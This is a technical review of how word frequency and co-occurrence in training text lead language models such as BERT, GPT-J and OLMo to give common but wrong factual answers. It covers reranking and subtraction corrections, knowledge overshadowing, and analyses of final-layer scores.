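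The idea is older than knowledge probes. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues used it to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything. They generated a long list of replies and ranked them partly by how well each reply predicted the user's message. In tests on Twitter conversations, the number of different words, as a share of all words generated, rose from 2.3% to 5.1%. They noted that reranking can't help if a good reply isn't on the list.

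SPE has the same limit. In the *Baaz* example, P-tuning ranked "Hindi" 41st, but SPE reranks only 15 candidates, so its first query must have placed "Hindi" in the top 15 before the reverse query was used. That part of the improvement came from different prompt vectors.

### BERT need not obey Bayes' rule

The derivation assumes that BERT's two probabilities are consistent with each other, but its training doesn't guarantee this. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a simple example of a contradiction. Suppose a model gives the second word of a two-word sentence a 90% chance of being "yes", and the first word a 90% chance of being "yes" if the second is. The probability that both words are "yes" is then 81%. But if the model also gives the first word a 10% chance of being "yes", and the second word a 10% chance of being "yes" if the first is, the same probability is 1%.

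In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) explain why models like BERT can contradict themselves in this way. With two words and two options for each, there are four possible sentences. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so only three can be set freely. A model that predicts either word from the other supplies four separate probabilities, which may not be consistent with any single set of sentence probabilities. A model that only predicts the next word avoids this problem because it calculates every sentence's probability in a single order.

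Young and colleagues measured the inconsistency in RoBERTa with sets of word pairs such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", placed in the same sentence. Eight conditional probabilities connect the words in each set, and any seven determine the eighth. The calculated value and the model's own differed by about 0.8 in natural logarithms, so one was more than twice the other. An error of that size in the reverse query would move an SPE score by 0.64. In the example above, A and B are 1.37 apart, so B would still win, but the error could change which answer wins when the scores are closer.

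SPE also departs from the formula when a name has several tokens, because it masks one token at a time and averages the results. BERT can then guess the masked token from the rest of the name, so the candidate object probably has less influence than the formula suggests.

These departures may explain why Li and colleagues found that reranking brought no gain with hand-written, mined or AutoPrompt prompts. They attribute the result to people or programs having chosen those prompts only for predicting objects. Another possibility is that common answers are correct so often on LAMA that penalizing them loses about as many correct answers as it gains. Xu and colleagues' subtraction lowered every LAMA score but raised the scores on WIKI-UNI. Li and colleagues tested SPE only on LAMA, so testing it on WIKI-UNI would help decide between the two explanations.

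### How much SPE gains

SPE had the highest P@1 of the methods Li and colleagues compared. SoftPrompt, in the table below, combines several tuned prompts that start from mined templates.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | 48.2% | 49.9% | 43.5% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| SoftPrompt | 48.8% | 51.0% | 40.6% |
| SPE | 50.3% | 53.1% | 47.0% |

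With BERT-base, SPE beats P-tuning by 2.1 points. SPE without reranking scores 48.7%, so training in both directions accounts for 0.5 points and reranking for the other 1.6.

Reranking the top ten answers raised P@1 by only 1.2 points, even though the correct answer had been in second to tenth place for 31.2% of the facts. Either the reverse query seldom favours the correct answer strongly enough to move it into first place, or it demotes nearly as many correct answers as it promotes.

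SPE's gain over P-tuning was larger on hard facts, which simple programs fitted to the training data can't predict. It was 4.2 points on these (39.4% against 35.2%) and 1.5 points on easy facts (77.4% against 75.9%). Weighted by the number of facts, about six-sevenths of the improvement comes from hard facts. By contrast, about five-sixths of AutoPrompt's gain over hand-written prompts came from easy facts. SPE's extra correct answers are therefore unlikely to come mainly from learning which answers are common.

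### What the averages can hide

A model can match the oracle's average word frequency without answering correctly. Suppose half of the films in a test are in English and half in Hindi. A model that answers "Hindi" for every English film and "English" for every Hindi film has the same average frequency as the oracle but gets every answer wrong.

The average also mixes the number of errors with their direction. A correct answer has the same frequency as the oracle's, so only errors contribute to the difference:

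average difference from oracle = share of errors × average difference within errors.

Suppose P-tuning gets half of the facts in a relation wrong, and its wrong answers are on average 0.4 more common, on the logarithmic scale, than the correct ones. The average log frequency of all its answers is then 0.20 above the oracle's. If SPE gets only 40% wrong, and its wrong answers are also 0.4 more common on average, its overall average is 0.16 above the oracle's. SPE is closer to the oracle even though its errors favour common words just as strongly, so some of that closeness may reflect its higher accuracy rather than a weaker bias.

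Li and colleagues chose the eight relations because they expected frequency to cause errors there. Repeating the comparison on the other relations would show whether SPE's answers are closer to the oracle mainly where a common answer is likely to mislead, or whether SPE tends to choose rarer words for all relations.

### Rarer words are often more specific

A preference for common words can be hard to tell from a preference for general ones. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared pairs of verbs from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. In pairs such as "talk" and "whisper", the general verb was on average about three times as frequent as the specific one. A method that answers "opera" instead of "music" may therefore have become more precise, less biased toward common words, or both.

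How often the rarer answer is also the more specific one depends on the relation. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 20,000 pairs of true answers from Wikidata, one more specific than the other, such as Ontario and Canada for where Toronto is. They tested how often picking the rarer word gives the more specific answer. They also checked which answer BERT-base assigns the higher probability to, with and without the subject in the prompt.

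| Relation | Rarer word is the more specific one | BERT-base prefers specific answer, no subject | BERT-base prefers specific answer, with subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 95.1% | 5.0% | 49.1% |
| Birthplace | 85.9% | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| Occupation | 52.9% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| Subclass of | 51.1% | 48.0% | 67.6% |
| Part of | 49.7% | 50.8% | 67.4% |

For places, rarer words are usually more specific. This affects three of Li and colleagues' eight relations: place of birth, place of death and work location. Rarer answers for these relations could just mean that SPE names cities where other methods name countries. The relations about languages and citizenship are a cleaner test, since a rarer language or country isn't more specific than a common one.

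SPE can also go wrong when the general term is correct. In one "subclass of" example, the dataset's answer is "river". P-tuning ranked it first, while SPE ranked "tributary" first and "river" third. (The example also lists "river" as the subject, probably by mistake.) Li and colleagues expect similar errors with "mathematics" and "algebra", or "FIFA" and "UEFA", and name "subclass of", "part of" and "member of" as the relations most at risk.

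The Bayes formula can produce such errors. Suppose the correct answer is "river", and the subject's name raises its probability from 20% to 40% and that of "tributary" from 2% to 15%. "River" is still much more probable, but SPE scores it −0.36 and "tributary" −0.29, so the penalty for common words replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

The published example doesn't show whether SPE favours "tributary" because it is rarer or because it is more specific. Huang and colleagues' data could separate the two explanations, because the more general word is the rarer one in nearly half of the 5,000 "subclass of" pairs. If SPE favours the rarer word in those pairs too, it is overcorrecting for frequency. If it favours the more specific word whether or not that word is rarer, specificity is the better explanation.

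### Comparing the two words within each error

A more direct test would look at each error separately and compare the chosen word with the correct one. For each error, the tester calculates

d = log₁₀ frequency of chosen word − log₁₀ frequency of correct word.

A positive d means the chosen word is more common. Both words should be of the same type and equally specific, such as two cities or two languages.

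The tester also needs to know what d would be if the model had chosen its wrong answers at random, because when the correct answer is a rare word, almost any wrong answer will be a more common word. The table shows four invented errors in a test where the only candidates are English, French, Turkish, Hindi, Urdu and Punjabi. The word frequencies come from Li and colleagues. The fourth column is the average d over the five wrong languages.

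| Correct | Chosen | d | Expected d, random error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Turkish | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Urdu | English | 1.93 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| Punjabi | Hindi | 0.66 | 1.17 | −0.51 |
| French | English | 0.10 | −1.15 | 1.25 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

All four chosen words are more common than the correct ones, with an average d of 0.79. Random errors would give an average of 0.36, so only the remaining 0.43 is evidence of a preference for common words. The first row is the error that P-tuning made on *Baaz*, where "Turkish" is barely more common than a random wrong answer from the six languages would be. The French case has the smallest d but the largest excess, because the model chose the only language whose name is more common than the correct answer.

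Given many errors, the tester could check whether the average excess is reliably above zero, and compare methods on the same facts. A positive excess would not prove masking, since a model that knows nothing about a film may also fall back on "English". To identify masking, the tester would have to check whether naming the film raised the correct language's probability relative to that of the chosen one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) compared the chosen and correct tokens inside newer models. They found that removing a direction associated with frequency can change the model's choice but rarely recovers the correct answer.

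Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and calculated how much more popular the chosen option was than the correct one. They kept the questions and correct answers the same and varied the popularity of the wrong options. In one version, every wrong option was more popular than the correct one. Among questions that five models had answered correctly without options, 99.8% of the errors in this version were choices of a more popular option. That figure is not evidence of bias, because the models were given no wrong options that were less popular than the correct one.

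Accuracy is more informative because the design doesn't fix it in advance. The table gives results for MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Wrong options more popular | Wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |

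The popularity of the wrong options barely affected the three smaller models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous options can be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question, which could cancel out their appeal. The two stronger models lost about nine points when the wrong options were more popular. This is better evidence that familiar names draw models to wrong answers, although page views measure how well known a person or place is, not how common the word is.

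## How does the training text come to favour a wrong answer?

A model may favour a wrong answer because it often appears with the subject, even if the answer isn't common overall. In articles about business, sport or travel, a large city can appear with its country or state more often than the capital does. A model that has learned which names appear together, but not how they are related, may answer "Toronto" for the capital of Canada. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A model completing "Barack Obama was born in" might choose Chicago, the place that appears most often with his name, regardless of the word "born".

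Subtracting the prompt's preference doesn't solve this problem, because the wrong answer gains its advantage only when the tester names the subject. The table shows this with invented probabilities.

| Answer | Capital prompt, no country | Capital prompt with "Canada" | Ratio | "Canada is often mentioned with" | Ratio of capital prompt with "Canada" to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.002 | 0.50 | 250 | 0.10 | 5 |
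| Ottawa | 0.002 | 0.40 | 200 | 0.02 | 20 |

Toronto still ranks first after dividing by the prompt-only probabilities. Ottawa ranks first only if the tester keeps "Canada" in the baseline prompt and removes the relation instead. The word "Canada" is evidence that Toronto is associated with the country, but not that it is the capital.

### How often a more frequent companion wins

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, call this preference co-occurrence bias. They tested GPT-Neo in three sizes and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. These models predict the next word and were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text. For each LAMA subject and each possible answer, Kang and Choi counted the documents that contain both. They skipped names of more than three tokens, which left out less than 6% of the facts.

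They first answered the questions using only the counts. Always choosing the candidate that shares the most documents with the subject got about 60% of the facts right when the candidates were limited to objects that are correct for at least one fact in the relation. GPT-J did about as well. How often a subject and object appear together is therefore a useful clue, and a model could score well on LAMA using little else.

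The models' accuracy fell as the correct object became rarer in documents about the subject. Larger models and models fine-tuned on LAMA facts were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell in the same way. The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile in place of those models' unpublished training text.

They then looked at GPT-J's errors. When asked who owns Bell Labs, it answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while the correct answer, Nokia, appears with it in 1,744. In 38% of the errors, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the correct one did. The table groups the errors by the share of the subject's documents that contain the correct answer.

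| Correct answer, average share of documents | Wrong answer, average share | Errors in which the wrong answer had the higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 72% | 38% | 15% |
| 37% | 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 31% | 56% |
| 9% | 29% | 70% |
| 5% | 30% | 78% |
| 2% | 26% | 85% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% |
| All errors: 46% | 35% | 38% |

Part of the rise in the last column is automatic. No answer can appear in more than 100% of the documents, so the first row has to be 0%. When the correct answer appears in only 1% of them, many wrong answers would appear in more, even if the model had picked them at random. The second column is better evidence, because even when the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, GPT-J's wrong answer appears in about a quarter of the subject's documents, which is probably more than a random candidate would. But a word such as "France" appears in many documents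 on any topic, so the figures don't fully separate words that are especially frequent with the subject from words that are common everywhere.

The last row also shows that this explanation does not cover every error. In 62% of the errors, the wrong answer did not have the higher count, and on average the correct answer appeared with the subject more often than the wrong one did.

The counts are rough because they only record how many documents contain both strings. GPT-J placed the Belgian film *La Promesse* in France. The title appears with "France" in 3,420 documents and with "Belgium" in 87. But "la promesse" is also French for "the promise", so many of those documents are probably not about the film.

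*Popular but Wrong* (2025) later found a similar pattern. It compared three possible predictors of a model's accuracy, each with the other two held constant: how popular the subject is, how popular the correct answer is, and how often the subject and answer appear together. The last correlated most strongly with accuracy.

But a frequent word doesn't always have the advantage. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia models, which were also trained on the Pile, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models were less likely to repeat the false capital if it was a common name such as Beijing than if it was a rare one such as Palikir. This may be because the training text names Beijing as the capital of China so often that the models are less likely to place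 it elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning on rare pairs

Kang and Choi tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning GPT-J on fewer facts. Within each relation, they removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of training facts whose objects appeared in the largest share of the subject's documents. For comparison, they removed the same number of facts at random.

On the original training facts, the model trained on rare pairs did better on rare facts and worse on frequent ones. On new facts, the two models did about equally well at every level of frequency. Training on rare pairs therefore helped GPT-J memorise the rare facts in its training set, but didn't make it rely less on words that often appear with the subject.

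This result doesn't show why the remedy failed. GPT-J may never have learned the rare test facts, in which case no change in how it tends to respond could have produced the answers. It may also have learned them, but this kind of fine-tuning was too weak to make it give them as answers.

### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models make factual errors even when all their training text is true. The researchers trained models on text in which they controlled how often each statement appeared. They use the term *knowledge overshadowing* for cases where a more common statement suppresses a less common one with similar wording. For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un", as if the word "singer" were missing from the question.

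The definition uses two groups of statements that share some words. In one of the paper's training sets, every statement begins "Where was this event location?" and then describes an event. The answer is "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for the sixth, in which the toy maker Majorette decides to move its headquarters. The facts are made up so that the models can't have learned them earlier. If the trained model answers "Dubai" for Majorette, the five common statements have overshadowed the rare one.

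Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

R = p("Dubai" | a Dubai event) in the denominator, and p("Dubai" | the Istanbul event) in the numerator.

If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of Dubai events and 45% of Istanbul events, R is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. An R of 0 means that the model never gives the common answer for the rare case, and an R of 1 means that the description of the event makes no difference to how often it gives the common answer.

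They expected R to depend on three quantities:

- *Relative popularity*, P, is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. In the Dubai example it is 5.
- *Relative length*, L, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets the rare case apart. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens and only "singer" sets it apart, so L is 7.
- *Model size*, S, is the number of parameters.

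To test this, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, changing one quantity at a time. P ranged from 2 to 100, and the Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the relation is

R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Raising P from 2 to 10 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 10 to 50, because both multiply P by five. The line can't continue indefinitely, since no model can give the common answer more than 100% of the time.

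They also used the fitted lines to predict R for models fine-tuned on artificial facts in ordinary language. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate. This is good evidence that the relation holds beyond random tokens, at least when the experimenter sets the proportions. The proportions in natural text can't be measured exactly, because nobody can count every way of expressing a fact.

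The result for model size is surprising because larger models usually remember more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models also compress more, and so merge rare cases into common patterns. Larger models don't necessarily make more factual errors in ordinary use, though. R applies to a rare statement at a fixed imbalance, and Kang and Choi found that larger models answered more LAMA questions correctly.

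### Removing the shadow

Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction called CoDA, which works without retraining. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and checks whether the model's predictions stay much the same. If they do, the model may have ignored that token. CoDA then scores each possible next token y by

score(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with the ignored token hidden).

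This is the same kind of subtraction as the correction for prompt bias, but it can hide any part of the prompt. In the Canada example, hiding "capital" would show how much "Canada" alone favours Toronto.

CoDA also drops any token whose probability is less than 1% of the top token's. In the earlier example where division put the irrelevant word C first, the top answer had a probability of 0.55, so CoDA would require at least 0.0055 and exclude C, which had 0.002. (A separate rule covers tokens that pass this test only with the full prompt.)

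| Model and test | Usual output | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, dates of artificial events | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| Mistral 7B, dates of artificial events | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B, random tokens | 21.6% | 49.5% |

These gains are evidence of masking. The prompts don't contain the answers, and the subtraction removes much of the rest of the prompt's influence, so a correct answer is unlikely to rank first unless the hidden token made it more probable. CoDA changed Llama 2's scores on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning by between −1.8 and +2.2 points, so the correction did little harm elsewhere.

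But an error can look like overshadowing even when the model never learned the correct fact. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, a model with public training text, for female AI scientists, and its answers included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The training text may still have mentioned individual women in the field, but OLMo may have learned little about them that the common pattern could overshadow.

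### Facts that a model accepts in only one direction

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's judgment of a fact can depend on which name comes first. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego.

The researchers counted how often each name, including its variants, occurs in Dolma, an 11-terabyte collection of OLMo's training text. They then chose Wikidata facts whose relation works both ways, such as marriage, and asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model yes-or-no questions about them. Because people and places can have several names, they tried up to 36 combinations per fact and counted the fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" to any of them.

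The first two columns of results are for pairs in which one name occurs at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times. The last column is for pairs in which both names are frequent.

| Relation | Frequent name first | Rare name first | Both frequent, in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9% | 45.0% | 66.6% and 67.3% |
| Sibling | 78.6% | 67.5% | 78.0% and 77.9% |
| Twin town | 17.6% | 11.0% | 23.1% and 23.2% |
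| Shares a border | 14.7% | 14.1% | 67.4% and 67.6% |

The difference is largest for spouses and not statistically significant for borders. It disappears when both names are frequent. It also doesn't depend on Wikidata's name order, since pairs listed with the rare name first gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the same tendency. He and colleagues suspect that the cause is word order in the training text, where famous people are more often the subject of a sentence and so come first.

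For at least 25.9% of the 1,005 married couples, the model answered "yes" when the famous name came first and "no" when the obscure name came first. If the "yes" means that the model knows the fact, missing knowledge can't explain the "no". But the model might be more likely to answer "yes" whenever a sentence opens with a famous name. Asking about pairs of people who aren't married to each other, with the names in both orders, would test this.

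### Never learned, or learned and outcompeted?

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but favoured another answer. More training text could help if the model never learned the fact, but a better prompt or correction could help only if it did.

A correlation between frequency and accuracy fits both explanations equally well. Suppose a model answers 80% of frequent facts correctly but only 20% of rare ones. It may have learned only a fifth of the rare facts, or it may have learned all of them but given a more common wrong answer in four cases out of five.

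The correlation doesn't even establish that frequency is the cause, because frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Elazar and colleagues tried to deal with this without retraining any model. They drew up a diagram of what influences what, then compared cases that match on the other influences Z:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z).

X is a property of the training text, such as which object appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that object. The left side is the probability of Y if someone set X deliberately. They found that the objects appearing most often with a subject influenced the answers of the 32 models they studied, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the diagram.

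In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found facts that OLMo 2 had learned by a certain point in its training, then went back to just before that point and retrained the model on altered text. When they replaced the documents in which a fact's subject and object appear together, accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the majority baseline. When they replaced every document that mentions either one, the model no longer learned the facts. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

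This shows that documents with both names help a model learn a fact but aren't the only source it learns from. It doesn't explain errors in a fully trained model, because a model can read about a fact many times and still favour a wrong answer.

To tell the two explanations apart, a tester needs separate evidence that the model has the fact. Calderon and colleagues get this evidence from an encoding test, which supplies the original passage. They found that models had more trouble naming a fact's subject than its object, but not when they could choose from a list. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly. These results rule out missing knowledge as the cause of many errors, but they don't show that a common answer caused them, since recall can also fail without a strong competing answer.

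Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested facts that compete with each other. They described a scientist in a way that fitted two candidates, added a detail that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose. In one illustration, the model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". They asked two further questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each candidate.

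| Model, with little or no reasoning | Knew both facts | Wrong choice although it knew both | Share of all wrong choices made knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.3% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.1% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

In more than half of its errors, each model had answered both questions correctly. Trouble with the word "not" is unlikely to be the main reason, because no model chose wrongly more than 3.4% of the time when the prompt kept the same description but added the candidates' profiles.

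Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, cause the errors. They couldn't check this against the training text because the developers haven't published it.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) supply some of the missing evidence in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They gave three existing models extra training on 50 pairs of invented people who shared four facts, and varied how often one of those facts appeared with each person. The more uneven the exposure, the more a mention of that fact moved the model towards the person it had appeared with more often. Their measure of this preference rose from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.01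 to 0.56 in Ministral 3. The fact was equally true of both people, so only its frequency can explain the change.

Which explanation is more common probably depends on how well known the subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts the answers of Llama 3 8B into correct answers, errors driven by associations with the subject, and other errors. For the least popular subjects, 1% of the answers were association errors and 94% were other errors. For the most popular subjects, 14% were association errors and 34% were other errors. The training text associates an obscure person with few things that could mislead a model, so missing knowledge is the likelier explanation for errors about that person. This is consistent with Kang and Choi's results, because their rare facts are those whose answer seldom appears with the subject, and the subject itself can be famous.

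No single experiment here both confirms that a model has learned a fact and then makes a competing answer more probable by changing only the training text. One could teach a model that an invented person was born in Oslo and check that it answers correctly. One copy of the model would then be trained on sentences about her studies in Rome, and a second copy on the same number of sentences about someone else. Suppose the first copy now answers "Rome" and the second still answers "Oslo". If her name still makes "Oslo" much more probable as a birthplace in the first copy than an unfamiliar name does, that copy has kept the fact, but "Rome" has become the more probable answer. If her name no longer has that effect, the new sentences have probably erased the fact.

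## What happens inside the model when a common answer wins?

A language model's internal state is a list of numbers that each layer of the network updates. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by each token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's score, or *logit*:

z(v) = h · w(v).

Here h is the final state and w(v) is the vector for token v. When the model converts scores into probabilities, a token that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

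A common word can get a higher score in this step just because it is common. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (2, 3). The first raises the scores of common words, and the second reflects what the model has learned about the subject.

| Token | Vector | Score with state (2, 3) | Score with state (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, wrong) | (2.0, 0.5) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| B (rarer, correct) | (0.5, 1.3) | 4.9 | 3.9 |

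A wins by 0.6, which makes it 1.8 times as probable as B. If we set the first number to zero, B wins by 2.4. Real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and frequency may not correspond to any single one. Researchers therefore look for a *direction*, a fixed mix of all the numbers, along which common tokens score higher than rare ones.

### A direction that favours common words

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that BERT and GPT-2 add a vector to their final hidden state just before comparing it with the token vectors. The added vector is the same for every prompt and makes common words more probable. Without it, the models' average predictions moved away from the word frequencies of their training text. The KL divergence between the predictions and those frequencies rose from 0.20 to 0.39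 for BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 for the smallest GPT-2. It rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 for the largest GPT-2, so the added vector has less effect in that model.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma models have no such added vector, but their token vectors still reflect frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single state that would make a model predict every token at its overall frequency in the Pile. They found a good approximation in every model they examined, from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They then measured how much of this state, d, each real prediction contains. If the amount is λ, the model's probability for a word w is proportional to

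(frequency of w)^λ × (support for w from the rest of the state).

"Music" is 17.8 times as common as "opera" in the word frequencies that Li and colleagues used. At λ = 1, "music" would start with a 17.8-fold advantage. At λ = 0.2 the advantage shrinks to 1.8-fold, and at λ = 0 it disappears.

Liu and colleagues found that λ is high at the start of a Wikipedia passage and falls as the model gets more context. It stays high if the tokens are in random order, and jumps back up if the passage changes topic. It is generally closer to zero in larger models. If knowledge probes behave the same way, common answers should have the largest head start on subjects the model knows least about, where there is also the least knowledge for them to hide.

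### Reading the answer in the middle layers

Researchers can check whether a model had evidence for an answer it didn't give by looking at its state before the last layer. The simplest tool, the *logit lens*, applies the model's last step to a middle layer's state, as if the network ended there. Because middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, a *tuned lens* first translates the state into the form that the last step normally receives.

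*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used a tuned lens on four models. In Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only about a third of the time at the end. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. But these tokens are mostly punctuation and words such as "the", so this doesn't show that a model starts with a common city or occupation and fails to correct it.

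Ruscio and Thompson looked for the correct answers in 13 models, giving each model 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts with accepted alternative names for the answers. Eight were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and five were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion. Each prompt began with three example questions. The models answered 11% to 28% of the questions correctly.

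Ruscio and Thompson counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer did not score highest among tokens containing a letter or digit. They then tried to read that token from the layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network. They counted it as readable if its best score in those layers beat the best scores of up to eight decoys, which were first tokens of other answers in the same relation.

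| Reader | Method | Readable failures, first eight models | Readable failures, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own last step | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Tuned reader | Translates the state first | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | Learns to score correct answers above decoys | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Control probe | Same training, but with a random candidate marked correct | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

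With eight decoys, a random pick would succeed one time in nine (11%), about as often as the control probe. The real readers do much better, but they often differ on which answers are readable. In the first eight models, all three agreed on only 9.8–16.0% of failures.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that the reader ranks a relation's common answers higher regardless of the subject. The decoys for a question are all different, so rare answers may appear among them more often than they appear as correct answers. Such a reader could then score above one in nine without using the subject. Trying to read the same token when the question names a different person would test this. If "Paris" is just as readable for someone born in Rome, the result reflects how common Paris is as a birthplace rather than evidence about the subject.

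### The selection margin

The correct token can be readable in the middle layers and still lose at the end. Ruscio and Thompson measure by how much it loses with the *selection margin*. If a is the correct token and b is its strongest rival, the margin is

M = z(a) − z(b).

A negative margin means that the rival wins. To see where the margin comes from, they split each final state h into the average state over all 500 questions, h̄, and the difference from that average. This splits the margin into two parts:

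M = [h̄ · w(a) − h̄ · w(b)] + [(h − h̄) · w(a) − (h − h̄) · w(b)].

The first part is the baseline, which shows which token the average state favours. The second part is specific to the item.

In the example with prompt-only probabilities of 0.80 for A and 0.05 for B, the subject's name multiplied B's weight by ten. In natural logarithms, with those probabilities as the baseline, the scores are:

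| | Baseline | Item-specific part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | −3.00 | 2.30 | −0.69 |
| A (wrong) | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Margin (B minus A) | −2.77 | 2.30 | −0.47 |

The evidence about the subject favours B, but it is 0.47 too weak to overcome the baseline.

In the first eight models, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 66.9–82.1% of failures. The wrong token's average advantage was between 1.05 and 2.03, which makes it roughly three to eight times as probable before the item-specific part is included. Baseline scores also rose with token frequency, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.57, so frequency accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in these scores. The baseline therefore reflects more than how common a token is.

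The baseline's preference for the wrong token also comes partly from how that token is chosen. It is the highest-scoring token out of thousands, and a token with a high baseline is more likely to score highest. Repeating the calculation for correctly answered questions would provide a useful comparison. If the baseline favoured the runner-up just as often there, it would not explain why the model gets some questions wrong and others right.

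### Removing the head start or adding support

Ruscio and Thompson tested the role of frequency by changing the final state and checking which token then came first. They built the frequency direction r by adding up all token vectors, each weighted by how far the token's log frequency lies above or below the average, and scaling the result to length 1. They then removed this direction from the state:

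h(new) = h − (h · r) r.

They compared this with raising the support for the correct answer. If u is the correct token's vector scaled to length 1, its support is h · u. They set this to T, the median support for correct answers among the questions that the model got right:

h(new) = h + (T − h · u) u.

A third change set the rival's support to its median level in those successful cases. The table shows how often the correct answer's first token then ranked highest.

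| Change to the final state | First eight models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7–5.4% | 0.7–1.1% |
| Random change of the same size | 0.5–2.1% | 1.5–2.7% |
| Set the rival's support | 2.6–7.6% | 1.2–5.9% |
| Set the correct answer's support | 83.0–92.2% | 47.0–85.4% |

(For Qwen3, the third change could only lower the rival's support, never raise it.)

Removing the frequency direction shifted the models towards rarer tokens. Compared with a random change, it improved the margin by 1.07 in Qwen2.5 3B and by 0.29 in Mistral 7B, but this was seldom enough for the correct token to win. In the Qwen3 models, it worked no better than a random change, even though the baseline favoured the wrong token in 75–85% of failures. Frequency therefore contributes to these errors, but weak support for the correct answer explains more of them.

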